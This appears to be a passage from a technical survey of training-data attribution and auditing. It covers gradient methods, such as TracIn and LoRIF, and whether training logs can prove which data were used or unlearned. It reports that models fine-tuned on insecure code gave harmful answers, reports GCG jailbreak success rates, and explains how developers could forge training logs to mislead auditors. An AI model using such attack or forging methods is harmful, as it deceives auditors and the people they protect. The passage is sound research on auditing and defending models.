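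The researchers also tried the dot product of training and test gradients at a single checkpoint. Its correlation with the effects of actually removing examples was close to zero, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same removals. This is direct evidence that similar gradients don't establish an effect, even over a short period. In-Run Data Shapley might do better than the dot product because it uses the current weights at every step, but it also ignores how later steps change the effect of an example's update.

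Scores that cover only a short period of training can't give any credit to data from before the checkpoint. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. The earlier code evidently helped the model learn arithmetic, but scores for the arithmetic steps alone would not show this.

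### Near-copies and groups

Removing one of many near-copies from the training data often changes the finished model little, because the model learns the same thing from the others, but removing all of them can change it a great deal.

Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and is trained for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each on an identical copy of an example with the loss ½(w − 1)². The weight ends at 0.995. It would end at 0.994 if any one copy were removed, and would stay at 0 if all of them were.

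| Measure of contribution | First copy | Last copy | Total for all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the updates | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.995 |
| Effect of removing one copy | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.029 |
| Shapley value | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0.995 |

The leave-one-out effects add up to only 3 per cent of the effect of removing all the copies. The copies' shares add up to the correct total here, but only because nothing else changes w. If the run continued with 50 steps that pulled w back towards 0, w would end at about 0.005, but the shares would still add up to 0.995.

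This matters if a publisher asks whether a news story that appeared on 50 websites affected a model. Scores based on removing one copy at a time could be close to zero for every copy, even if the model learned the story only from those copies. An auditor would have to identify the copies and remove them together.

MAGIC has the same problem because it predicts a group's effect by adding up individual scores. In the example with 50 copies, it predicts the removal of one copy exactly, but its predictions get worse as the group grows:

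| Copies removed | Predicted fall in w | Actual fall in w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.0057 | 0.0096 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.995 |

In real tests, the loss of accuracy depends on the task. When Chen and colleagues removed a random 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 instead of 1 per cent, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the measured results fell from 0.91 to 0.78. For the model fine-tuned on short stories, it stayed above 0.99. But removing a random 5 per cent of a dataset almost never removes all 50 copies of an example, so these tests don't show how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing them all.

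Lee and colleagues deleted whole groups and found a similar gap. Worked examples were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average score was near zero. The researchers then continued training from the point where the skill was appearing, each time leaving out 3,200 of 25,600 blocks for eight epochs.

| Blocks removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
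|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Explanations in words | 143.7 |
| Short programs | 139 |
| Simple facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

An auditor who averaged the scores would have concluded that worked examples made little difference, but without them the model learned nothing useful for the test. The comparison isn't exact, because the scores measured the loss over 100 steps, while the deletion experiments lasted much longer and measured correct answers. Worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

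## What can be audited when the run kept no per-example record?

Most developers keep no record of what each example contributed, so an auditor usually has to work from checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. At each checkpoint, the auditor computes the loss gradients for a training example and a test example and takes their dot product. The result shows whether a small step on the training example would have lowered the test loss at that point, but not whether the training program took such a step there.

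### TracIn

The best-known method of this kind is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In its ideal form, every training step uses a single example. The credit that example z receives for a test example z' is the total fall in the test loss over all the steps that used z:

Σ [ℓ(θ_t, z') − ℓ(θ_{t+1}, z')]

Each step belongs to one example, so the credits add up to the whole fall in the test loss between the start and end of training. With mini-batches the loss falls once for the whole batch, and Pruthi and colleagues see "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change" among its members. They therefore give each example in a batch the same first-order credit that In-Run Data Shapley computes during training:

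(η/B) · g_test · g_i

On a small MNIST network, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 across steps and test images. That supports the estimate for a whole batch, but it doesn't test how the formula divides credit among its examples.

Ideal TracIn needs the weights at every step, and the auditor has to choose the test examples before training. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, avoids both requirements. Its score is

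Σ η_i · g_test(θ_i) · g_z(θ_i)

where the sum runs over the checkpoints, θ_i are the weights at checkpoint i, and η_i is the learning rate in the period before it. The formula assumes that training used each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It computes the gradients at the first checkpoint after the example's actual use.

### What the checkpoints leave out

A score computed at a checkpoint can have the opposite sign from one computed at the moment of the update, because the weights differ. Suppose a model has one weight w, the test loss is ½(w − 1)² and a training example has the loss ½(w − 0.5)². Training uses the example when w is 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the next checkpoint is saved when w is 0.8.

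| Weight | Training gradient | Test gradient | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual use) | −0.5 | −1 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 (checkpoint) | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.006 |

The training example helped when the program used it, because increasing the weight w lowered both losses. By the checkpoint, w had passed the value that minimizes the training example's loss, so TracInCP scores the example as harmful.

TracInCP also ignores the actual batches and their order, as an ordinary influence function does. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, since the order would be different in another run. That suits someone improving a dataset, but an auditor usually asks about one particular run. The formula can score a text that was never in the training data as if training had used it at each checkpoint, so a high score is not evidence that the developer trained on the text.

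The optimizer's state is often missing too. If a checkpoint includes AdamW's two running averages, the auditor can rescale each gradient roughly as the optimizer would have. If it contains only the weights, the auditor has to use the SGD formula or estimate the averages.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracInCP on a network that trained on CIFAR-10 for 270 epochs in batches of 1,000. The run made 13,500 updates, and the scores used nine checkpoints and only the last layer. The researchers had mislabelled 10 per cent of the images, and they ranked all the images by self-influence, which is an example's score for its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two older methods.

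Self-influence is an easy case, however. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, and a mislabeled image tends to have a large loss and a long gradient. The test shows that TracInCP can find mislabeled images, but not that it can link an output to the training examples that influenced it.

The choice of checkpoints affects the results. In the CIFAR-10 test, the epoch-30 checkpoint flagged more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the epoch-150 checkpoint flagged more trucks. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and advise against the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates. But the Pythia measurements described earlier suggest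 that the opening steps have an unusually large effect on the finished model, which an auditor who follows this advice could miss.

### LESS and LoRIF

Storing full gradients is impractical for a large model. With 7 billion weights and two bytes per entry, the gradients of a million examples would take up 14 petabytes per checkpoint.

LESS, which Xia and colleagues developed in 2024 to choose fine-tuning data, computes gradients only for the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model, then reduces their dimension with a random projection. It starts with a warm-up that fine-tunes the model on a random sample of the data and saves the weights and the optimizer's state. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) follows this procedure and uses 5 per cent of the data for the warm-up. LESS applies Adam's rule to each training example's gradient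 as if the example were alone in its batch, then ranks the examples by the cosine between the result and the gradients of the target examples, so a gradient's magnitude doesn't affect the example's rank.

The warm-up supplies the optimizer state that an auditor might lack, but this state comes from a new, short run. The scores describe how the data would affect a model in that state, which may differ from how the data affected the model in the original run.

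*LoRIF* (2026) compresses the gradients further. It starts with the kind of random projection *dattri-LLM* also offers. In the settings that Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Follow the Gradient*, this turns a layer's gradient for one text into a 32 × 32 table of 1,024 numbers. LoRIF then replaces the table with the closest single outer product u ⊗ v and stores only the 64 numbers in u and v. An auditor can then compare two compressed gradients with the ghost dot-product.

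The second step keeps only the strongest pattern in the table. For a table with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the closest single outer product has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), which keeps nine tenths of the squared length but loses the 1. The compressed record can't be used to answer questions that depend on that weaker part of the gradient.

The saving is large. The table below shows the storage for 3.8 million examples, the largest set in the LoRIF tests, at four bytes per number. The last column assumes a model with 500 linear layers.

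| Stored for each layer | Numbers per example | One layer | 500 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full projected table | 1,024 | 15.6 GB | 7.8 TB |
| One outer product | 64 | 1.0 GB | 490 GB |

*LoRIF* tests models from 124 million to 70 billion weights, but uses only the final checkpoint. For the smallest model, GPT-2 small, it compares its scores with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. For a model with 7 billion weights, it uses a tail-patch test, which trains for one more step on the top-ranked examples and checks whether the target text becomes more probable. This test takes much less compute than retraining, but it measures the effect of adding the examples again at the end of training rather than leaving them out from the start.

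Model size is no longer the main obstacle. In a speed test, *dattri-LLM* runs several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion weights using four H200 GPUs. However, the test scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens each, a tiny part of any training set.

### Tracing a loss of safety

Fine-tuning can make a language model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the training examples look harmless. Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to look for the examples responsible. This method drops LoRIF's correction for the curvature of the loss and uses only the last four blocks of layers. It processed the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. If each block has seven linear layers, the compressed gradients take up about 6.7 GB.

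Their first experiment used models that began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code after being fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5 per cent for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50 per cent.

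These scores weren't checked by retraining. The models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so some of the difference in scores may reflect which code they had already seen rather than which code caused the harmful answers.

The second experiment did include retraining. Reddy and colleagues scored every Tulu 3 example against 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, removed the top-scoring 20 per cent and fine-tuned several models on the rest, with three random seeds each. They then attacked the models with GCG, which adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

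| Data removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% chosen by a language model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% chosen by an earlier gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% chosen by SimpleLoRIF | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 per cent is relative to the original rate. For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The models also resisted a second, conversation-based attack somewhat better than before. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on all the data.

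This is good evidence that the removed examples, as a group, made the models easier to attack, but much weaker evidence about any single example. The filter removed 39 per cent of the WildJailbreak subset, and the removed examples include plain refusals of harmful requests. Removing 40 per cent of the data instead of 20 brought the attack success rate for the small Llama model back up to 39 per cent, so the examples further down the ranking seem to have done more good than harm.

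Reddy and colleagues computed all the gradients on Qwen 3 0.6B, not on the models they retrained. The scores therefore predicted how the data would affect other models and didn't reconstruct any particular run. They also noticed that the filter favoured certain kinds of example, such as solutions in which a Python program crashed. They call these patterns only suggestive, because they didn't test them by retraining models with only those examples removed.

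### Tracing one part of a model

An attention head is a component of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier tokens. Some heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the head makes "B" more likely to come next. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced these heads to the training examples that helped form them.

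The adapted influence function uses only the gradients of the induction head's own weights, and it replaces the test loss with a measure of how strongly the head promotes the correct continuation of a repeated pattern. Using only those gradients leaves out indirect effects, such as an example that improves an earlier head on which the induction head depends.

For four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, the researchers scored every example in the part of training when the heads appeared. They then retrained the models over that period with the original data order, settings and random seeds. In some runs they blocked the gradients of the highest-scoring examples, up to 10 per cent of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. Blocking these examples made the heads appear later, and adding copies made the heads appear sooner. The same changes to random examples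 had little effect.

Retraining confirmed that the examples affected when the heads developed, but the heads reached a similar strength in the end whether the researchers had blocked or copied those examples. In another test, a head continued to develop even when they blocked 95 per cent of the examples in the period. The paper describes the high-scoring examples as necessary, but these results suggest that they mainly sped up something the model would have learned from almost any text. An auditor who looked only at the finished model might find no effect.

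Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files and strings of meaningless characters. To test whether the repetition mattered, the researchers generated new text with similar patterns and added it to the training data. By the end of the period, induction heads in the four models were 10 to 16 per cent stronger than without the added text. This supports the idea that repetition matters, whichever documents contain it. The researchers also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but didn't retrain those models, so nobody has confirmed the scores at that scale.

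### Working backwards from an output

Gradient methods usually estimate how a training example would affect an output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse this approach in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They take a text the model generated and train two copies of the finished model on it for ten steps each, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

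For small steps, this works for the same reason that a dot product does. If a step on text A lowers the loss on text B, a step on B usually lowers the loss on A. The advantage is that the auditor can score the training examples from their losses alone, without computing their gradients. But the absolute value of the change in loss doesn't show whether an example made the output more or less likely.

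The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on 230 million tokens from Wikipedia and on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. They used a version of the tail-patch test that measures how much one training step on the top-ranked examples changes the probability of the generated text, in either direction.

| Examples used in the step | Random | BM25 word search | Text similarity model | Bidirectional method |
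|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, top 1 | 1.6% | 159.1% | 43.5% | 133.8% |
| Wikipedia, top 20 | 8.9% | 68.3% | 14.5% | 76.7% |
| Gutenberg, top 20 | 42.8% | 104.4% | 258.5% | 470.7% |

The word search did better for a single factual source, as it had for paraphrases in the tests of In-Run Data Shapley. The bidirectional method had its clearest advantage on literary style, which the model seems to learn from many passages at once.

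The tail-patch test favors examples whose gradients closely match or oppose that of the output, and the method uses nearly the same criterion to select examples. Retraining is a more independent check, but Berdoz and colleagues did it for only four Gutenberg outputs, removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples. The loss on the outputs rose more than when they removed examples chosen by other methods. Their training examples also overlapped, with each 256-token block starting 128 tokens after the start of the previous one. Removing one block therefore left most of its text in the blocks on either side, which may have made the measured effects smaller.

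### Form and content

A gradient score can be high because two texts share a topic or because they share a form. Topic and form are often correlated in ordinary datasets, where factual questions, for example, tend to be multiple choice. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The formats fall into three classes: two-way judgements such as true or false, choices among four labelled options, and structured answers in JSON.

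They computed gradients for 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations and compared the sets by cosine similarity, correcting for gradient variation within each set. Different benchmarks in the same format class had a similarity of about 0.4. The same questions in different format classes had a similarity of about 0, no higher than sets that shared neither questions nor format. The pattern held for eight models from four families and at checkpoints throughout pretraining.

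Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected in its original tests. In the selection for a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the whole pool. In the selection for a benchmark that requires written reasoning, examples with reasoning were 2.4 times as common as in the pool.

The gradients can still be correct, since learning to answer with a single letter does lower the loss on a multiple-choice test. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format can improve benchmark scores. But an example's high score doesn't show that it taught the relevant knowledge or skill. The finding may also be weaker for longer texts, because the gradients covered only the answers, and an answer such as "B" or "True" has very little content for a gradient to reflect.

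The same doubt applies to the safety audit. The earlier gradient method in that comparison, by He and colleagues, subtracts an example's similarity to safe answers from its similarity to unsafe answers to the same prompts. This should cancel much of what the two kinds of answer share, including topic and form, but the method reduced successful attacks less than SimpleLoRIF did. Some of SimpleLoRIF's benefit may therefore come from removing examples with a particular form. Reddy and colleagues could test this by removing random examples of the same length and format as those the filter chose.

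Gu and colleagues tried to make the scores less sensitive to wording. Their method, CIGA, makes several versions of each target example with small changes in wording or layout. It then compares gradients only in the layer of the model where they are large but change little between versions. It combines the resulting ranking with one that a separate text model produces based on similarity of meaning.

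To measure consistency, they selected the top 5 per cent of the training data with five versions of the same target examples. The table gives the average overlap between each pair of selections, as a percentage of the examples that appear in either.

| Model | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 48.2 | 49.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 35.7 | 48.7 |

Most of the improvement came from using a single layer, since removing the ranking by meaning lowered the overlap by only about two points. Even with CIGA, about a quarter of the examples chosen for LLaMA-2-7B changed when only the wording changed. For the Qwen model, LESS was more consistent than CIGA on one of the five benchmarks.

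A method can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that ignored the model altogether could give perfectly stable rankings. Gu and colleagues retrained models on the selected data, and these models scored on average 1 to 2 points higher than models trained on a random selection. They didn't retrain without the selected data or test the large changes of answer format that Kim and colleagues used. CIGA is a partial remedy for sensitivity to wording, but we don't know whether it solves the problem of format.

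### Comparing batches before and after use

If a developer publishes the order of the training data as well as the checkpoints, as with Pythia, an auditor can measure some effects without computing gradients. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the model has trained on some batches and not yet on others. If the order is random, the auditor can estimate from the unused batches how the loss on the used ones would have changed if the model had not trained on them.

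Suppose the program uses batch A between the first and second checkpoints, and doesn't use batch B until after the third. The table shows the average loss on each batch.

| Checkpoint | Batch A | Batch B | Extra fall for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before A) | 3.00 | 3.02 | |
| 2 (after A) | 2.60 | 2.75 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 0.06 |

Between the first two checkpoints, the loss fell by 0.40 on A and by 0.27 on B. The model's general improvement accounts for about 0.27 of the drop on A, so training on A itself accounts for the other 0.13. By the third checkpoint this advantage had shrunk to 0.06, so about half of the memorization specific to A had been lost. Repeating the calculation for many batches and checkpoints gives a memorization profile, which shows how strongly the model memorizes data from each part of training and how long that memorization lasts.

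Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Its main assumption is that, without training on A, the losses on the two batches would have fallen by the same amount. This is plausible if the training order is random, but not if it moves from easy to difficult texts. The method makes no assumption about how each example contributes to an update, so it works with AdamW, Muon, gradient clipping and batch normalization.

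The comparison needs whole batches because single examples vary too much. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 between examples, the difference between two averages over 1,024 examples has a standard error of about 0.009, so an effect of 0.13 is easy to detect. With one example from each batch, the standard error is about 0.28, which is too large to detect that effect.

The comparison measures only memorization of the batch itself. If training on A improved the model's grammar in a way that also helps with B, the subtraction removes that benefit. Copies also reduce the measured effect, because the model's predictions of a text improve less when its batch comes up if the text has already appeared elsewhere in training. To find out whether a batch affected some other ability, the auditor would have to restore the preceding checkpoint, including the optimizer's state, and replay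 that part of training without the batch. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 100,000 steps, replaying the interval between two checkpoints takes about 1 per cent of the original training compute.

### Totals or single examples?

Many audit questions are about a kind of data and don't require a score for every example.

| Audit question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did computer code help the model learn arithmetic? | A total for the source |
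| Did pictures of trucks affect how a classifier labels cars? | A total for the class |
| How long does the model remember what it was trained on? | Averages over batches |
| Which article did the model draw on for this answer? | Single examples, grouped with their near-copies |
| Which labels are wrong? | Single examples |
| Does one person's medical record still affect the model? | Single examples |

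Auditing a source's total influence takes much less storage than auditing each example. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that TracIn scores can be summed over a dataset. An auditor therefore needs only one stored gradient per source and checkpoint, however many examples the source contains. A few unusual examples with very large gradients can dominate the total, though.

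A total can also hide opposite effects within a source, as happened with the worked examples in the arithmetic experiment. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that removing a document, giving it more weight and changing the whole mix of data are different interventions, so a score for one doesn't predict the effects of the others. The most direct test of what a source contributed as a whole is to train a smaller model without it.

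Sometimes a single document is too large a unit. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues, who looked for the sources of toxic language in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many high scores came from common function words or from isolated tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers instead discouraged the model from learning small clusters of high-scoring tokens (about 2 per cent of the total) during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

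## Can a training log prove which data were used or removed?

Suppose a publisher claims that a developer trained a model on one of its articles, and the developer denies it. Or suppose a hospital reports that it has removed a patient's record from a diagnostic model at her request. In both cases, the obvious evidence for an outsider to check is the training log. Attribution methods rely on the log being accurate, but here the developer or hospital may have a reason to alter it.

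An auditor can check a log by repeating its steps. The auditor trains from one checkpoint on the next batch in the log and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues proposed this check in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", to show that someone had done the work of training a model. If every step matches, the logged batches could have produced the model, but this doesn't prove they did, because different batches can produce the same update.

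### Forging a step

Forging means finding other data that yield nearly the same update. In the four-example batch for the one-weight model, example 1 has input 1 and target 5, so its gradient at w = 2 is −3. An example with input 3 and target 7 has the gradient (6 − 7) × 3, which is also −3. A developer could hide example 1 by logging this other example in its place, and an auditor who repeated the step would still get 2.05.

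The two gradients match only at that weight. At w = 2.05, they are −2.95 and −2.55, so the developer needs a new substitute for every step that used the example. But the checkpoints stay the same, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

A model owner might avoid honest retraining to save computation, or because it could replace a good model with a very different one. In a small example from *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025), training settles at either −2 or +2, and changing only the first of 20 data points moves the result from one to the other.

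### The argument that logs can't prove removal

Removing an example's influence from a trained model is called unlearning. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither the weights nor a log can prove it. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model could have come from a dataset if, and only if, some valid log leads to that model using only examples from the dataset.
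2. Rounding differs between computers, so an auditor must accept a step if the repeated weights are within some small distance ε of the logged ones.
3. If the examples are independent draws from one source, large batches give updates close to the source's average. The chance that a batch of b examples misses this average by more than ε is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² is the variance of single-example updates, summed over all the weights.
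4. Two batches that are both within ε of the average are within 2ε of each other, so either can replace the other in the log if the tolerance is 2ε.
5. A developer who can choose the batch size and draw new examples without limit can make such a match almost certain at every step of a run of limited length.

So for any tolerance above zero, some datasets have logs that fit equally well after the developer has replaced every example.

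The theorem relies on very large batches, which need so many examples that the developer first has to add new ones to the original dataset. Thudi and colleagues therefore prove that almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely separate dataset can forge, but not that a developer can forge a finished run on the original dataset.

The batches may also have to be enormous. In the one-weight model, single-example updates have a variance of 0.0425. With ε at 0.001, the formula requires 4.25 million examples per batch to keep the chance in step 3 to at most 1 per cent. With ε at 10⁻⁶, it requires 4.25 trillion. Smaller batches may suffice, because the formula is cautious and a forger can search for a good match instead of relying on chance. Still, a result that allows batches of unlimited size is weak evidence about batches of ordinary size.

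Some methods define unlearning as reaching weights that training without the example could have produced. Thudi and colleagues argue that if forging is possible, the original weights already meet this definition, so a developer could claim to have unlearned the example without doing anything. A training log would not rule out such a claim. They conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check that the developer followed it.

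The first conclusion is convincing because a forger chooses substitutes by comparing them with the update that the deleted example helped produce, so that example still shapes the supposed new run. In honest retraining, the deleted example has no part in choosing the batches. A definition can require that the example have no such influence, but an auditor can't tell from the weights whether the developer complied.

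Which examples the program used is a fact about the run, and forging only limits how well a log can prove that fact to someone else. Thudi and colleagues also call data attribution ill-defined wherever forging is possible, which goes too far when the record is honest.

### Forging errors and rounding errors

Thudi and colleagues also tested forging in practice, on a small image network trained on MNIST. To hide one image, their program drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were about 10⁻⁶ away from the logged ones.

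Whether an auditor would notice depends on the size of ordinary rounding errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured them. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. On graphics processors, the order often depends on which one runs fastest in a test at the time. The table gives the largest differences the researchers found when they repeated training steps on the same type of network, with batches of 100.

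| Mode | Same type of processor | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic (fixed order) | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

A forging error of 10⁻⁶ is a hundred times the normal rounding error on the same type of processor, so an auditor using that type of processor would notice it. But an auditor who has to allow for a different processor in deterministic mode would need a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶ to avoid rejecting genuine logs, and the forged step might pass.

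Suliman and colleagues tested existing forging methods on several models. When they replaced a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error in two common number formats, and about 100 times the largest rounding error in bfloat16, a less precise format. When they replaced a single example, the error varied more, from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the rounding error. An example is easy to replace if the model already predicts it well, because its gradient is small, and much harder to replace if its loss is large, as is common early in training.

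They conclude that existing methods can't fool a well-informed auditor. This conclusion is well supported for the models they tested, which had at most 5.7 million weights, but less certain for large language models. In bfloat16, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the error from rounding. Large models are often trained in such low-precision formats, with thousands of sequences per batch, so one sequence usually has little effect on an update.

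A forger can also exploit the tolerance by making the learning rate so small that almost any data would pass the check, an attack that Suliman and colleagues attribute to Fang and colleagues. An auditor therefore has to check both the distance between the weights and whether the logged settings are plausible.

### Exact recomputation

Another response is to allow no error. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) give conditions that guarantee a step is unforgeable and that an auditor can check quickly at a checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Baluta has presented the test as a way to settle copyright lawsuits.

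According to Suliman and colleagues, the analysis behind the guarantee covers existing attacks, which look for substitutes within the training data, but doesn't rule out attacks that use specially constructed examples. Zero tolerance also requires the original seeds, software and type of hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* investigates whether the developer could instead give the auditor extra information to eliminate differences between their processors' results.

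Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during later training until the final models clearly differ. An auditor who can recompute training exactly can therefore replay a long stretch of it without returning to the logged weights after each step. If recomputation is inexact, rounding errors also grow, even when the log is honest, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that the log is false.

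### Batches of one

Forging is harder when each batch holds one example, because the forger has to match that example's gradient and can't adjust other examples to make up the difference. Suliman and colleagues prove that two different examples never have exactly the same gradient in a fully connected classifier with the usual loss and one correct class per example.

The earlier forgery, which replaced one example with another, worked because the model had only one weight. Suppose the model also had a bias, a learned number added to every prediction, and that the bias was currently zero. The gradient for the bias is the prediction error, which is −3 for the original example and −1 for the substitute, so the forgery would fail. Dixit and colleagues prove more generally that in linear regression with a bias, no two different examples have the same nonzero gradient.

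For larger batches, exact forgeries can exist. Let d be the number of inputs, d₁ the number of units in the first hidden layer and b the batch size. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many changes to the inputs leave a fully connected network's gradient the same if

d·b > d₁(d + b)

For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a network with 100 units in its first hidden layer meets this condition once a batch has at least 115 images. A network with 784 or more units in that layer never meets it, although forgeries could still exist. The changed images may contain impossible values, such as negative brightness, so an auditor could reject them. Finding a forgery made only of valid images is much harder, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that it may not be computationally feasible.

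Even when each batch contains a single example, the log can't show which of two identical texts the developer used, because both have the same gradient. Near-copies can cause the same problem because their gradients can be very similar.

### How rare are the substitutes?

Dixit and colleagues calculate what fraction of all possible examples would give a gradient within a tolerance ε of a particular example's gradient. For linear regression with d inputs, the fraction shrinks in proportion to ε^d when ε is small. Suppose there are ten inputs, the particular example's gradient has length 1, and ε is 0.001. If input vectors have length at most 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1, their formula gives a fraction below about 10⁻²⁹.

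For more general models, the fraction shrinks as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which changing the example barely changes its gradient. If most changes to an image leave its gradient almost the same, r is close to d and the guarantee is weak.

These results show that a randomly drawn example is very unlikely to work as a substitute if the data are spread widely enough over the possible values. But a forger can also construct substitutes, and Dixit and colleagues show how to do this for linear regression by solving equations. They expect such examples to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. That is plausible for artificial images, but much less so for a near-copy of a news story, which is ordinary text.

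The findings look contradictory mainly because they assume different things about the forger and the auditor.

| Work | Substitutes available to the forger | Error the auditor accepts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thudi and colleagues, theory | Unlimited new examples, with batches of any size | Any amount above zero | Some datasets can always be forged |
| Baluta and colleagues | Other training examples | None | No forgery possible at the sampled steps |
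| Suliman and colleagues, tests | Other training examples | Measured rounding error | Forgeries usually detectable |
| Suliman and colleagues, theory | Any input values | None | Impossible for batches of one, sometimes possible for larger batches |
| Dixit and colleagues | Random draws | A small amount | Substitutes very rare |

Researchers still disagree about how much error an auditor should accept. If the auditor recomputes the updates on the original hardware, an exact match is strong evidence that the log was not forged by a known method. A tolerance wide enough to allow for unfamiliar hardware makes the log only weak evidence of whether a large batch included a particular example.

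### Proving the procedure

A developer can also prove that it followed a fixed procedure. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, which hides the data but reveals any later change to it. To delete an example, the developer retrains the model with a mask of one bit per example, where 0 removes the example from every gradient and 1 keeps it. Later masks can't turn a 0 back into a 1, and the developer can't secretly add data, because the committed dataset never changes.

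Next, a verifiable random function chooses the batches. It produces random-looking numbers and a proof that the developer didn't pick them. Without this function, a forger working with 256 examples, one deletion and batches of ten could choose from about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ batches. With it, each epoch has only 26 batches, and the developer controls none of them. This makes forging much harder, but Wang, Wu and colleagues don't establish how likely an approximate match still is.

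Finally, the developer proves whether any example in a batch has a gradient close to the deleted example's. This check would flag a near-copy, but it isn't clear what should be done with it. Removing the copy could violate another owner's rights, and people could abuse a rule requiring removal to get legitimate data removed.

The tests covered single training steps on tiny models. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, proving one step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 420,000 steps would take about four and a half days even for this network. These tests don't show that the method is practical for a language model.

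### Subtracting stored updates

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so some developers might prefer to reverse the updates that used the deleted example. Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed in 2020, stores the update from each batch and a list of the examples in that batch. To delete an example, the program subtracts the update from every batch that contained it.

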